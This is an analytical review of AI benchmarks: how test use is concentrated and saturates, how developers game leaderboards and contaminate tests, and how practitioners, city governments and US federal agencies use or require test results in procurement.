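Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covered more of the unsuccessful tests. Of the 3,765 image and language benchmarks they studied, only a small minority had come into wide use. A large fraction had moved quickly towards saturation, the point at which the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. *DataFinder* (2023) found a similar concentration in the datasets that papers used. In every field it examined,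 more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving around a German city.

The data in these studies mostly predate the chatbot boom that began in late 2022. Before then, the leading systems came from university groups as well as companies, and researchers announced most results in papers.

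### What companies reported in 2025

In the newest large count, *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded the benchmarks that 11 developers named when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were each named by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Six or more developers named 17 of the benchmarks, or about 7%.

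This is compatible with what Koch and colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. A few tests can dominate while most others appear once or twice, and the Gini coefficient would still be high. The most popular test in 2025 was AIME 2025, taken from an American school mathematics competition. It appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular test appeared in 16.0%.

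Companies also have less reason than researchers to want a fair comparison, which weakens the network effects described earlier. A company whose model is best at writing code but mediocre at mathematics would rather publish its coding score. For instance, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that two Indian developers gave no score on GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions. Outsiders could not tell whether the developers had skipped the test or had run it and withheld the result.

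Two companies may run the same test differently. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that choices at each stage, including the wording of the prompt, can change a score enough to make any two results hard to compare. Companies also disagree about what a test measures. LiveCodeBench was designed to test programming, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under headings such as "reasoning".

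Developers increasingly write the tests as well. Among the benchmarks that Western developers used, 52.3% of authors worked in industry, and the figure was 64.5% for benchmarks published in 2025. In 36 cases, a developer had wholly or partly created a benchmark that it then used to advertise its own model. This might produce better tests, because the people who know most about what current models get wrong often work for these companies, but it also lets a company choose the measures on which it competes.

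Developers kept mentioning Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, after a review reported errors in it. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the test's chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only ones. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the test came after that review, though there is no way to know how many there would have been without it.

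Baack and colleagues looked only at announcements, not the longer technical documents in which developers report most safety results. Their data cover one year, so they cannot show a trend in fragmentation. The study also treats SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test from August 2024, as a 2025 release, which makes its figures on how quickly developers adopt new tests less reliable.

### Benchmarking as a sport

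In *AI as a Sport*, Orr and Kang (2024) compare benchmarking to organised competition, in which some people write the rules, others check whether a result is valid, and recognised institutions decide who has won. In AI, the people who choose the questions and the scoring method write the rules. The referees might be the staff of a leaderboard or a platform such as Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests. As in sport, a competitor can follow every rule and still put most of its effort into skills that matter only in the competition.

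Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that whoever can define a benchmark and get others to adopt it directs the work of thousands of researchers who had no say in it. A group working on a language with few written texts, for instance, may get little recognition for its progress because the popular tests are in English. Branford and Kraft do not think this requires bad intentions, but they call it an avoidable injustice because the largest companies have the power to change the system and benefit from leaving it as it is.

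Branford and Kraft answer the objection that anyone can publish a benchmark by arguing that few people can get one adopted. The counts of little-used tests support this argument, but they do not show that a wider group of rule-makers would have chosen better tests. Researchers might converge on a few benchmarks under any arrangement because shared tests are useful.

A company has a conflict of interest when it funds a benchmark used to evaluate its own models. When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it advertised the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the creation of the problems, and the two organisations had agreed not to disclose this until the launch. OpenAI had also promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. None of this proves that the score was wrong.

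### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from game results. Because visitors keep writing new requests, companies cannot memorise the questions in advance.

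In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms.

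Picking the best of several scores gives a company an advantage even if the versions it submits are identical. Suppose a company submits ten copies of one model, and each rating varies by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten will average about 15 points above the model's true rating. A company that can submit only one copy doesn't get this advantage.

The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every provider, and that some companies simply submitted more models than others. They disputed some of the paper's figures, including those on how open models were represented. They also argued that a released model keeps receiving new votes, so any early advantage from luck soon disappears.

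That last point is a good answer to the example of ten identical copies, but companies submit versions that differ. If one version wins because it is chattier and more flattering, fresh votes will confirm its lead, and the company will have learned how to please the site's visitors. Fresh votes also help only if the company releases the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised the Arena rating of an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download ranked far lower once the site added it. In a later interview that Branford and Kraft cite, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

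Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. The paper's strongest evidence is the number of private versions. The effect on final rankings is less certain, because outsiders cannot see the ratings companies chose not to publish.

### When the score becomes the goal

People change their behaviour when others judge them by a number. Sociologists call this reactivity. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder used interviews with deans, admissions officers and others to find out how American law schools had responded to the annual rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*.

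Besides trying to teach better, the schools worked directly on the measures used in the ranking. Some moved applicants with low entrance-test scores into part-time programmes, because the ranking counted only full-time students' scores. Some hired their own graduates to raise the number with jobs. Schools also shifted scholarship money from low-income applicants to those with high test scores, and spent heavily on brochures for the academics and lawyers who rated each school's reputation.

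Each of these moves made the ranking a worse measure of quality. At first, a high employment rate was reasonable evidence that employers valued a school's graduates. Once schools started hiring their own graduates, the rate partly reflected their efforts to raise it. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Espeland and Sauder also found that rankings could be self-fulfilling. Many of the people rating a school's reputation knew little about it except its previous rank, so a school that slipped for a trivial reason could lose standing, then good applicants, and end up worse. A poor benchmark score could similarly put off an AI company's customers and researchers, leaving it with less money to improve its next model.

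A school can comply with a standard on paper without changing what it does, but it could not easily ignore a ranking that every applicant had read. Even deans who thought the ranking was nonsense reorganised their schools around it. A benchmark can therefore strongly affect what developers build even if it measures nothing buyers care about.

Unlike law schools, AI developers can train a model on a test's answers. Freiesleben and Zezulka explain that a test score predicts performance on new questions only if the developer did not train the model on the test, and if the questions are numerous enough and representative of the problems that matter. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, if they had appeared before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the easy problems added later. The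 older problems had most likely been in its training data.

Developers seldom give outsiders enough information to detect this. The review cites a study of 30 models, only 9 of which came with any report on how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

Competition does not always ruin a test, though. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* contrasts critics' warnings about Goodhart's law with the long period in which benchmarks worked. The best evidence that a benchmark can remain useful under competition comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who in 2019 built a new set of test photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. After years of competition on the old photographs, models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones, but their ranking hardly changed.

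A ranking can thus stay accurate through years of competition even when the scores have become too high. That may be good enough for a researcher choosing between two methods. But a buyer who needed at least 80% accuracy would have been misled by a model that scored 85% on the old photographs and 73% on the new ones. The evidence also comes from image recognition, where researchers trained their models on a fixed set of data. It may not apply to language models, because companies now train them on much of the internet, which can include the test.

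### Saturation and broken questions

Benchmarks often lose their place as the default because models become too good at them. For years, researchers tested new methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998. The best methods now identify about 99.87% of the digits correctly, and researchers consider the problem solved.

Hard tests now reach this point much faster. When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4, the most difficult part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the 50 problems. About 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had since corrected errors and cut the set to 43 problems. The corrections might have raised the early score a little, but dropping seven problems makes almost no difference, since three correct answers out of 43 would still be only 7%.

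The test also has so few problems that each is worth about 2.3 percentage points, and a future model could beat GPT-6 Astra by at most about one problem. If an organisation had written Tier 4 into a two-year contract when the test was released, almost every system would have failed it at the start, and it would have stopped distinguishing between the best systems before the contract ended.

Errors in a test matter more as scores rise, because they may cause a larger share of the remaining failures. SWE-bench Verified is an example. It gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of a bug, then runs automated checks to test the model's repair. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a more reliable subset of an earlier benchmark, made up of 500 problems that human programmers had screened.

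In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the 500 problems, which it picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked problems that were likely to be faulty. But the flawed problems it found make up at least 16% of the 500.

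OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two faults make each other worse, because a check that accepts only the original programmer's repair will pass a model that has memorized it and fail one that produces a different, equally good solution. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore reflect how many repairs a model has memorized.

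OpenAI stopped using the test and recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder set of problems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks were also broken.

In both cases, a developer was judging tests of its own products. A company has a motive to discredit a test on which its progress has stalled or a rival is ahead. But OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, so it was criticising its own work, and it had recommended SWE-bench Pro only months before finding fault with it. Other researchers can check the claims about flawed problems because the problems are public, but it is harder for them to check what was in each company's training data.

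A benchmark can stay in use long after specialists have lost confidence in it. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2020, was still among the ten most popular tests in Baack and colleagues' count for 2025, although researchers had found that many of its listed answers were wrong. One advantage of an old test is that everybody already has a score on it. Leading companies may drop a test when they no longer gain from reporting their scores, while smaller developers may keep using it to show that they are catching up.

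### What citation counts cannot show about buyers and laws

The number of papers that mention a test does not show whether buyers or regulators require it, and a citation count includes papers that criticise the test as well as papers that use it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by researchers at the European Commission's research centre, concludes that policymakers should not rely on citations to decide which tests to trust.

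Researchers and buyers often want different things from a test. The review describes work on datasets about criminal defendants, which researchers use to compare methods for making algorithms fairer. A paper can serve that purpose very well and earn many citations but still be a poor guide to whether a court should use a particular risk score. In medicine, another study compared existing benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted help with and found no benchmarks for the most urgent requests. A hospital that chose its tests by citation count would end up with well-known tests of tasks its doctors had not asked for help with.

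A test can also be important without being cited. Virginia's law on face recognition gives NIST's results legal force whether or not academics cite them. To find out whether a benchmark affected a purchase, researchers have to examine the purchase or ask the people who made it.

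## Interviews and audits: what buyers do with test results

Hardy and colleagues' 19 interviews are still the fullest account of how people use benchmarks to choose AI systems. They found that people use benchmarks more to rule models out than to select them, and later interviews with product teams broadly agree. In government purchases, officials often had no usable test result or did not know they were buying AI.

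### What 19 practitioners said in 2024

Hardy and colleagues interviewed people over Zoom in September 2024, recruiting them through contacts, referrals, and posts on LinkedIn and X. Eight interviewees worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. They included professors, engineers, a nurse and a venture capitalist, but no one with the title of procurement officer. The study is therefore more informative about how people who build or study AI choose between models than about how an office runs a tender.

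In research, beating the benchmark was often enough. The leader of one AI team said a paper would not get published if its method failed to do so. Product and policy staff had to decide whether a model was good enough for people to rely on, which they could not determine from a ranking. One engineer described legal models that all scored between 70 and 80%. He did not know whether to trust them or wait for 95%, and the answer would change if human lawyers scored only 60%.

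Low scores had clearer consequences. When a score fell, engineers looked for a mistake, sometimes working late to fix it before a release. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A good result usually led to more testing. A scientist who built safety tests said he got nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a model because of a benchmark.

The interviewees did not all agree. One software developer had never seen anybody launch a product, or hold one back, because of a benchmark. When Hardy and colleagues sorted the transcripts by theme, they tagged 10 passages as describing decisions based directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing decisions that a result influenced, and 2 as describing cases where it made no difference. These are counts of passages, so one interviewee could account for several.

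Interviewees built internal tests because public tests did not reflect what end users do or did not match their company's definition of safety. Some kept their questions secret so that no developer could train a model on them. Another company had given up automated tests and judged its models' answers by hand because the improvements it cared about were too subtle for a score to capture.

### Why a pass proves less than a fail

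Hardy and colleagues cite a 2021 study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, that followed five AI tools in a US hospital. All five came with accuracy figures based on cases that experts had labelled, and none met the expectations those figures had created. Five tools in one hospital are a small sample, and a tool can disappoint its users and still help them. But the study followed tools in use, so it is better evidence of a gap between scores and performance in practice than interviewees' opinions of benchmarks.

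If such gaps are common, it makes sense to treat low and high scores differently. Suppose a hospital is considering 100 models for summarising patients' notes, and 20 of them would do the job well. It uses a general reading test that 19 of those 20 pass, along with 40 of the 80 unsuitable ones. The hospital can reject all 41 models that fail and lose only one suitable model. But only 19 of the 59 that pass are suitable, so it still has to do most of the work of finding them.

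Benchmarks screen out more than they select because the test is easier than the job. If the test were harder than the job, passing would be convincing, but failing would not be very informative. This finding may therefore depend on which benchmarks people were using.

Hardy and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a theory of technology acceptance that Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003. The theory names four influences on whether people take up a new tool:

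- *performance expectancy*, the belief that the tool will do what they need;
- *effort expectancy*, the belief that it will be easy to use;
- *social influence*, the belief that people who matter think they should use it;
- *facilitating conditions*, the belief that they have the infrastructure to support it.

In Hardy and colleagues' view, benchmarks did well on three of the theory's four influences: they were fairly easy to run, they usually came with software, and everybody else reported them. They failed on the one the theory treats as most important, because product and policy staff did not expect a score to reveal how a model would perform in use. The theory can therefore explain why companies report scores that their customers do not rely on. The venture capitalist in the sample said public benchmarking had become "like propaganda".

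The explanation is plausible but imprecise. Hardy and colleagues inferred the four beliefs from conversation rather than measuring them separately. All their interviewees also used benchmarks to compare models, so they must have expected some benefit. More accurately, benchmarks met their expectations for comparing models but not for deciding whether a model was good enough. The interviewees who were happiest with benchmarks had a measure close to the job itself, such as the share of words that speech recognition software gets wrong.

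### Product teams and a city government since 2024

Later studies have found habits similar to those Hardy and colleagues found in 2024. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed another 19 practitioners between February and May 2025. Most built products on language models that other companies had trained. Seven mentioned using public benchmarks or leaderboards when first choosing a model, including one who used them to narrow the search. None ran a full public test suite on a finished product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless" for his purposes.

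They relied on people instead. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts such as lawyers, and 12 began with "vibe checks", informal trials to see how the system felt. One data scientist did report an F1 score, a standard accuracy measure, because her colleagues wanted a single number, though they did not necessarily know what it meant.

Teams also struggled to act on their own results. If a company's chatbot gives an employee the wrong holiday allowance, the fault may lie in the instructions to the model, in the search that found the document, or in the model itself. A team that can't identify the cause doesn't know whether buying a different model would help. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap. It gives buyers another reason to discount a test, even one that measures the right thing.

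Large companies have similar habits. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that teams spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and only 36.3% had proper ways to evaluate their systems.

Individual users test models informally too. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media. They found that 82% had tested models with their own prompts or tasks, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. The 86% figure is less striking than it looks, because one such experience in years of use would be enough for a "yes".

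Itzhak and colleagues also reworded coding problems from two public benchmarks to suit particular kinds of user, such as a beginner, and asked AI judges to compare two models' answers from that user's point of view. The preferred model changed in several comparisons, while neutral rewording mostly left the order unchanged. The experiment shows that a ranking can depend on the user, but because the judges were AI systems, it doesn't show that real beginners would agree with them.

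For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Amsterdam city government staff, from data scientists to policymakers, about choosing language models. Even technical staff did not recognise common benchmarks such as MMLU, and they could not tell what a score meant for their own project. Yet interviewees said that raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model, even if another might work equally well and fit the city's values better.

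The city responded by building its own guide to more than 30 models. The guide converts scores for factuality and honesty into ratings from 1 to 5, and also covers bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. No model was best on every measure, so the choice depends on whose priorities count. An advisory board of city experts rated inclusion highest. In a survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot cared much more about quality and factual accuracy.

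Samson and colleagues include city employees who built the guide and had some interest in finding existing leaderboards inadequate. Their interviews also came before the guide, so the interviews cannot show whether the guide changed anyone's choice.

### How far to trust these accounts

Interviewees may understate how much scores affect them. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that people want to appear competent, and few professionals gain by admitting that they picked the top-ranked model. This is a reason to take the Amsterdam interviews seriously, although those staff were predicting their behavior rather than reporting it.

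People may also forget that benchmarks shaped the shortlist. Suppose a team uses a leaderboard to cut 30 models to 5, then picks one after a week of trials. They will probably say that the trials decided it, but the leaderboard eliminated 25 of the 29 models they rejected. Similarly, models with poor scores may have dropped out long before anyone discussed launching them, which might explain why the software developer in Hardy and colleagues' study had never seen a benchmark decide a launch.

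Interviews should be more useful if they ask about particular events. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), an interview study of how computer science researchers use leaderboards, asked each participant to describe a specific time when a score had directly influenced a decision. Such accounts still rely on memory, but they are easier to check than general opinions.

Small samples can miss less common behaviour. If none of 19 randomly chosen practitioners ran a full benchmark suite, the true share could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. These samples were also not random. Hardy and colleagues report that people who had decided against using benchmarks made up a much smaller part of their sample, and 92% of Itzhak and colleagues' volunteers used AI tools daily. A manager who simply accepted the model included in the company's cloud contract has little reason to answer an invitation to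 discuss benchmarks.

### Federal purchases

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could examine contracts as well as ask officials what they remembered. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and Commerce, and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. GAO interviewed officials at all five agencies and studied 13 acquisitions in depth across all of them except Commerce. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. GAO chose the cases for variety and does not claim they represent all federal purchasing.

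Some agencies did test products before committing to them. For Maven, a programme that looks for potential military targets in images, officials tried several vendors' products under small contracts before making larger purchases. GSA ran performance tests on leading models for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' chatbots. It repeats the tests, partly to judge whether a new version of a model is worth its price, which is often much higher.

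The clearest case of an evaluation stopping a project came from the Department of Veterans Affairs. The department had paid for software to look for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. It dropped the software in January 2023, before putting it into regular use, because officials found the software did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost.

This fits the interviewees' claim that poor results lead to rejection, except that the department compared the software with what it already had. GAO gives no example of a published benchmark deciding an award. Price alone could also rule out a product. The Army rejected a proposal for targeting software that would have cost around $300,000 per vehicle, or more than $500 million in total, a year.

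Officials at all five agencies had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after signing a contract. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist, because AI services are so varied and complex. At Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to help assess benefits claims struggled even to write the criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts.

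#### Trade-offs between speed and control

How an agency bought a system affected whether it could require testing. A new contract lets an agency set its own requirements, but senior leaders at Veterans Affairs said awarding one could take two years. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy an AI tool for disaster planning because it could not otherwise meet its deadlines. The terms of that contract prevented it from requiring the vendor to test the tool after the award.

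Vendors also offered AI that nobody had requested. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warns that without suitable contract terms they may face unexpected costs or a model that becomes less reliable over time. Defense agreements outside the normal purchasing rules can attract companies that rarely work for the government, but they may be less transparent and accountable.

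Most of the contracts GAO studied were for services. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems said results depended more on the quality of the vendor's service than on the quality of its algorithms. If they are right, even a perfect benchmark of the model would fail to measure much of what the agency is paying for.

#### Results that nobody wrote down

GAO recommended that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA each require their staff to record what they learn from buying AI and share it through a common online library. All four agencies agreed. The lessons GAO wants them to share include useful contract terms for testing, but the recommendations do not require more testing.

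In a second FEMA purchase, officials found that a model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to make mistakes in regions that looked unlike its training images. They gave the vendor feedback to improve the model but kept no record of the feedback, so other FEMA staff using the same contract would have had no warning. FEMA later extended its use of the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026, Homeland Security had retired the system.

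### City purchases with no test to ask for

City governments have less expertise and less bargaining power. In April 2024, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh (2024) sent the White House budget office evidence from interviews with 17 employees in six US cities. The completed study, *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), appeared later that year and draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Both documents describe the same project, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

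Most of the employees interviewed by April 2024 found it difficult to tell when a purchase involved AI. Some vendors added AI features to office software that a city already used, without telling the staff responsible for overseeing AI. In another city, officials hired a company to grade the condition of streets so that they could decide which to repair. They had bought a professional service and did not realise there was a model to test. A council member later noticed that the grades favoured some of the wealthiest districts, and the city then discovered that an AI model had produced them.

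Many other purchases never went through a formal tender. Below a certain price, an employee can often pay with a city purchasing card. Cities also use free online tools, accept donated software, or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. Johnson and colleagues conclude from interviews, not a count of purchases, that cities get most of their AI in these ways. If they are right, adding a benchmark to the standard tender documents would leave most city AI untested.

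#### Scores that staff could not use

When cities did ask for results, staff could not always interpret them. One privacy manager's department asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but did not know what value was good enough. The idea of a "script" predicts this mismatch between the reader a test is designed for and the staff a city has. Each vendor also tested its product on its own data, so staff could not compare bids.

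A vendor's assurance could be misleading without being false. One city wanted translation software for its large Vietnamese community, and the vendor said it had trained and tested the system on Vietnamese. After the purchase, the city found that the software handled the residents' dialect badly.

Short trials worked better in at least one case. A city paid for a brief trial of a chatbot for residents and found, before committing to a long contract, that it made things up and responded unpredictably. But trials take staff time, and employees told the researchers they would also like public benchmarks for licence plate readers, voice recognition and translation. These are narrow tasks, so a score can come close to measuring how well a product does the job.

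#### Who could say no

Vendors often refused to provide any information. When cities asked for accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or whether a vendor would train its models on city data, some vendors declined to answer and others said the information was proprietary.

An IT director asked for basic information about a model's performance and turned the product down because of the answer she received. Her city required an AI review before any such purchase and treated the answer as unacceptable. In other cities, the employees who reviewed AI had no power over the final decision, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

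## Purchasing rules and contracts: where AI tests appear

Many of the officials described in the last section could not get test results from vendors, or had no contract term that let them run tests themselves. The US government has since written purchasing rules that require vendors of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to hand over benchmark scores and accept government testing. The rules do not specify which tests to use or what score is good enough.

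### From White House policy to contract terms

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set the policy. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. It tells agencies to test products before choosing one, where practicable, and lets them choose the test.

OMB memo M-26-04, from 11 December 2025, covers only LLMs. It carries out an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. Agencies may buy only LLMs developed according to two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, as Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains. To check this, agencies must at least ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy and for a model, system or data card, in which the developer describes the product. *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government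 Contractors* includes an extract listing what belongs on the card, such as "model evaluation scores on LLM benchmarks".

Benchmark scores are now part of the paperwork for a federal LLM purchase, but a vendor can apparently supply whichever scores it already publishes. Because developers report different benchmarks, two bidders could both comply without sharing a single test. An agency could also collect the scores and never compare them.

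GSA, which buys for the whole government, turned the policy into contract terms. On 28 September 2026, it issued clause GSAR 552.239-7001 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing regulation that can take effect before formal rulemaking. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA says formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment.

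The clause applies when an LLM is a "material feature" of the purchase and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It generally does not cover features incidental to a product, so the chatbot that a vendor added to GSA's building maintenance software without being asked might well have been exempt.

#### The right to test

The testing provision goes back to GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the draft, the government could run automated assessments of an AI system "at any time using its own benchmarks", and the vendor had to provide the necessary tools and interfaces. The tests would cover the product as government staff use it, including its settings, so the results would be more informative than a score for the underlying model alone.

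The March draft listed bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as possible subjects for assessment, along with anything else the government chose. The final clause, as quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, keeps the government's right to run automated assessments on the same subjects. Neither the draft nor the quoted passage names a public benchmark or sets a passing score.

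Agencies do not have to use this right. It also applies to products already under contract, so a test result can affect whether the government keeps a product but not who won the original award. The final clause lets the government suspend use of an LLM "at any time", whereas the drafts allowed suspension until the vendor fixed its performance problems. This strengthens the buyer's position but makes the test less important, because an agency no longer needs a bad result to stop using a product.

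Terms on model updates may matter more in practice. A vendor can replace a model several times during a contract, and a score for the old version may not hold for the new one. The March draft asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to keep the old and new models available side by side for 30 days before a major change, which would give an agency time to rerun its tests. The final clause requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that makes outputs more biased or less accurate or weakens safety guardrails. But many contractors sell products built on another company's model, and Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that they depend on the model's developer for this information.

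The March draft also barred AI systems from refusing government requests under the vendor's discretionary policies. Many safety benchmarks award points for refusing dangerous requests, so a vendor might have had to choose between scoring well on safety and complying with the contract.

### The retreat from "unbiased AI principles"

GSA promoted ideological neutrality as a purchasing requirement before OMB issued its memo. In August 2025, it made products from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI available to agencies across the government. Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing service, said at the time that GSA was looking for models that put truth and accuracy ahead of ideological agendas, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

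As the table shows, the requirement became stricter in the second draft of the clause and then much weaker. The wording of the June draft comes from two legal commentaries, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause, September 2026 |
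|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system is truthful and nonpartisan | Ensure that the LLM is truthful and nonpartisan, and keep partisan bias out of its training data, prompts and settings | "Reasonable efforts" to make the LLM answer factual questions accurately and objectively |
| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
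| Vendor's liability for removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if it broke the principles | Reasonable costs, if it broke the principles | At most 25% of the value of the affected order |

#### Why neutrality was hard to test

A model's truthfulness about settled facts, such as the year a treaty took effect, is fairly easy to test, but its neutrality is harder to test. Suppose an official asks a model whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs. Economists disagree about how much it does and under what conditions. One grader might accept a summary of the dispute as neutral, while another might find it slanted because of the studies it mentions first. A benchmark needs an answer key, so whoever writes the key for such questions decides what counts as neutral.

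Vendors also worried that they would not see the government's benchmarks or methods. The March draft did not require the government to disclose them. According to Jenner & Block, the June draft required disclosure only if the government took action against a vendor for bias.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, told GSA that implementing the principles was infeasible. It asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to use "widely available evaluation methods" instead of undisclosed government ones. It also argued that a company that builds on another developer's LLM often cannot control how that model behaves. Its members would benefit from a lighter duty, but some people with no products to sell raised similar objections. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed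 the final clause and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually.

Civil liberties groups were more concerned about political pressure. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but says she does not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter clause to do much less harm, though he thinks an official could still use the duty of objectivity to pressure a vendor.

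Vendors must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles if an agency asks, and the executive order still limits what agencies may buy. An agency therefore has to make sure a model is neutral, even though its contract no longer defines neutrality.

#### Secret tests and fair ones

There are reasonable arguments for and against publishing the government's test questions. Developers can train on published questions, which makes the scores much less informative. But if the government keeps everything secret, vendors cannot prepare for the test or challenge mistakes. Secrecy also weakens what Porter saw as the main attraction of numbers for officials under suspicion, because outsiders cannot repeat the calculation.

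In NIST's face recognition tests, vendors know the method but never see the photographs. GSA could adopt a similar compromise by publishing its method and some sample questions while keeping the other questions secret. This would probably work for tests of accuracy. It would work less well for tests of neutrality, because vendors could dispute almost every entry in an answer key for political questions, whereas nobody seriously disputes whether two photographs show the same person.

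### Tests of the government's own

The right to run benchmarks is of little use to an agency that has no benchmarks to run. Several federal bodies have started building tests or writing guidance on how to run them, but most of this work is at an early stage.

#### USAi

On 18 March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced an agreement to improve testing on GSA's USAi platform. CAISI agreed to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows. The two bodies also promised guidelines and checklists that other agencies could use.

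Testing AI on real work could give buyers more relevant scores. For example, GSA staff use USAi to draft purchasing documents, and a test could count the corrections a contracting officer has to make to a draft, which no general examination would measure. Sharing the results would also spare small agencies the cost of running their own tests. But the announcements describe what the two bodies intend to do, without specifying a benchmark, a minimum score or a completion date.

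#### NIST AI 800-2

NIST wrote its draft testing guide, NIST AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff. NIST calls the practices preliminary and accepted comments on this first draft until 31 March 2026.

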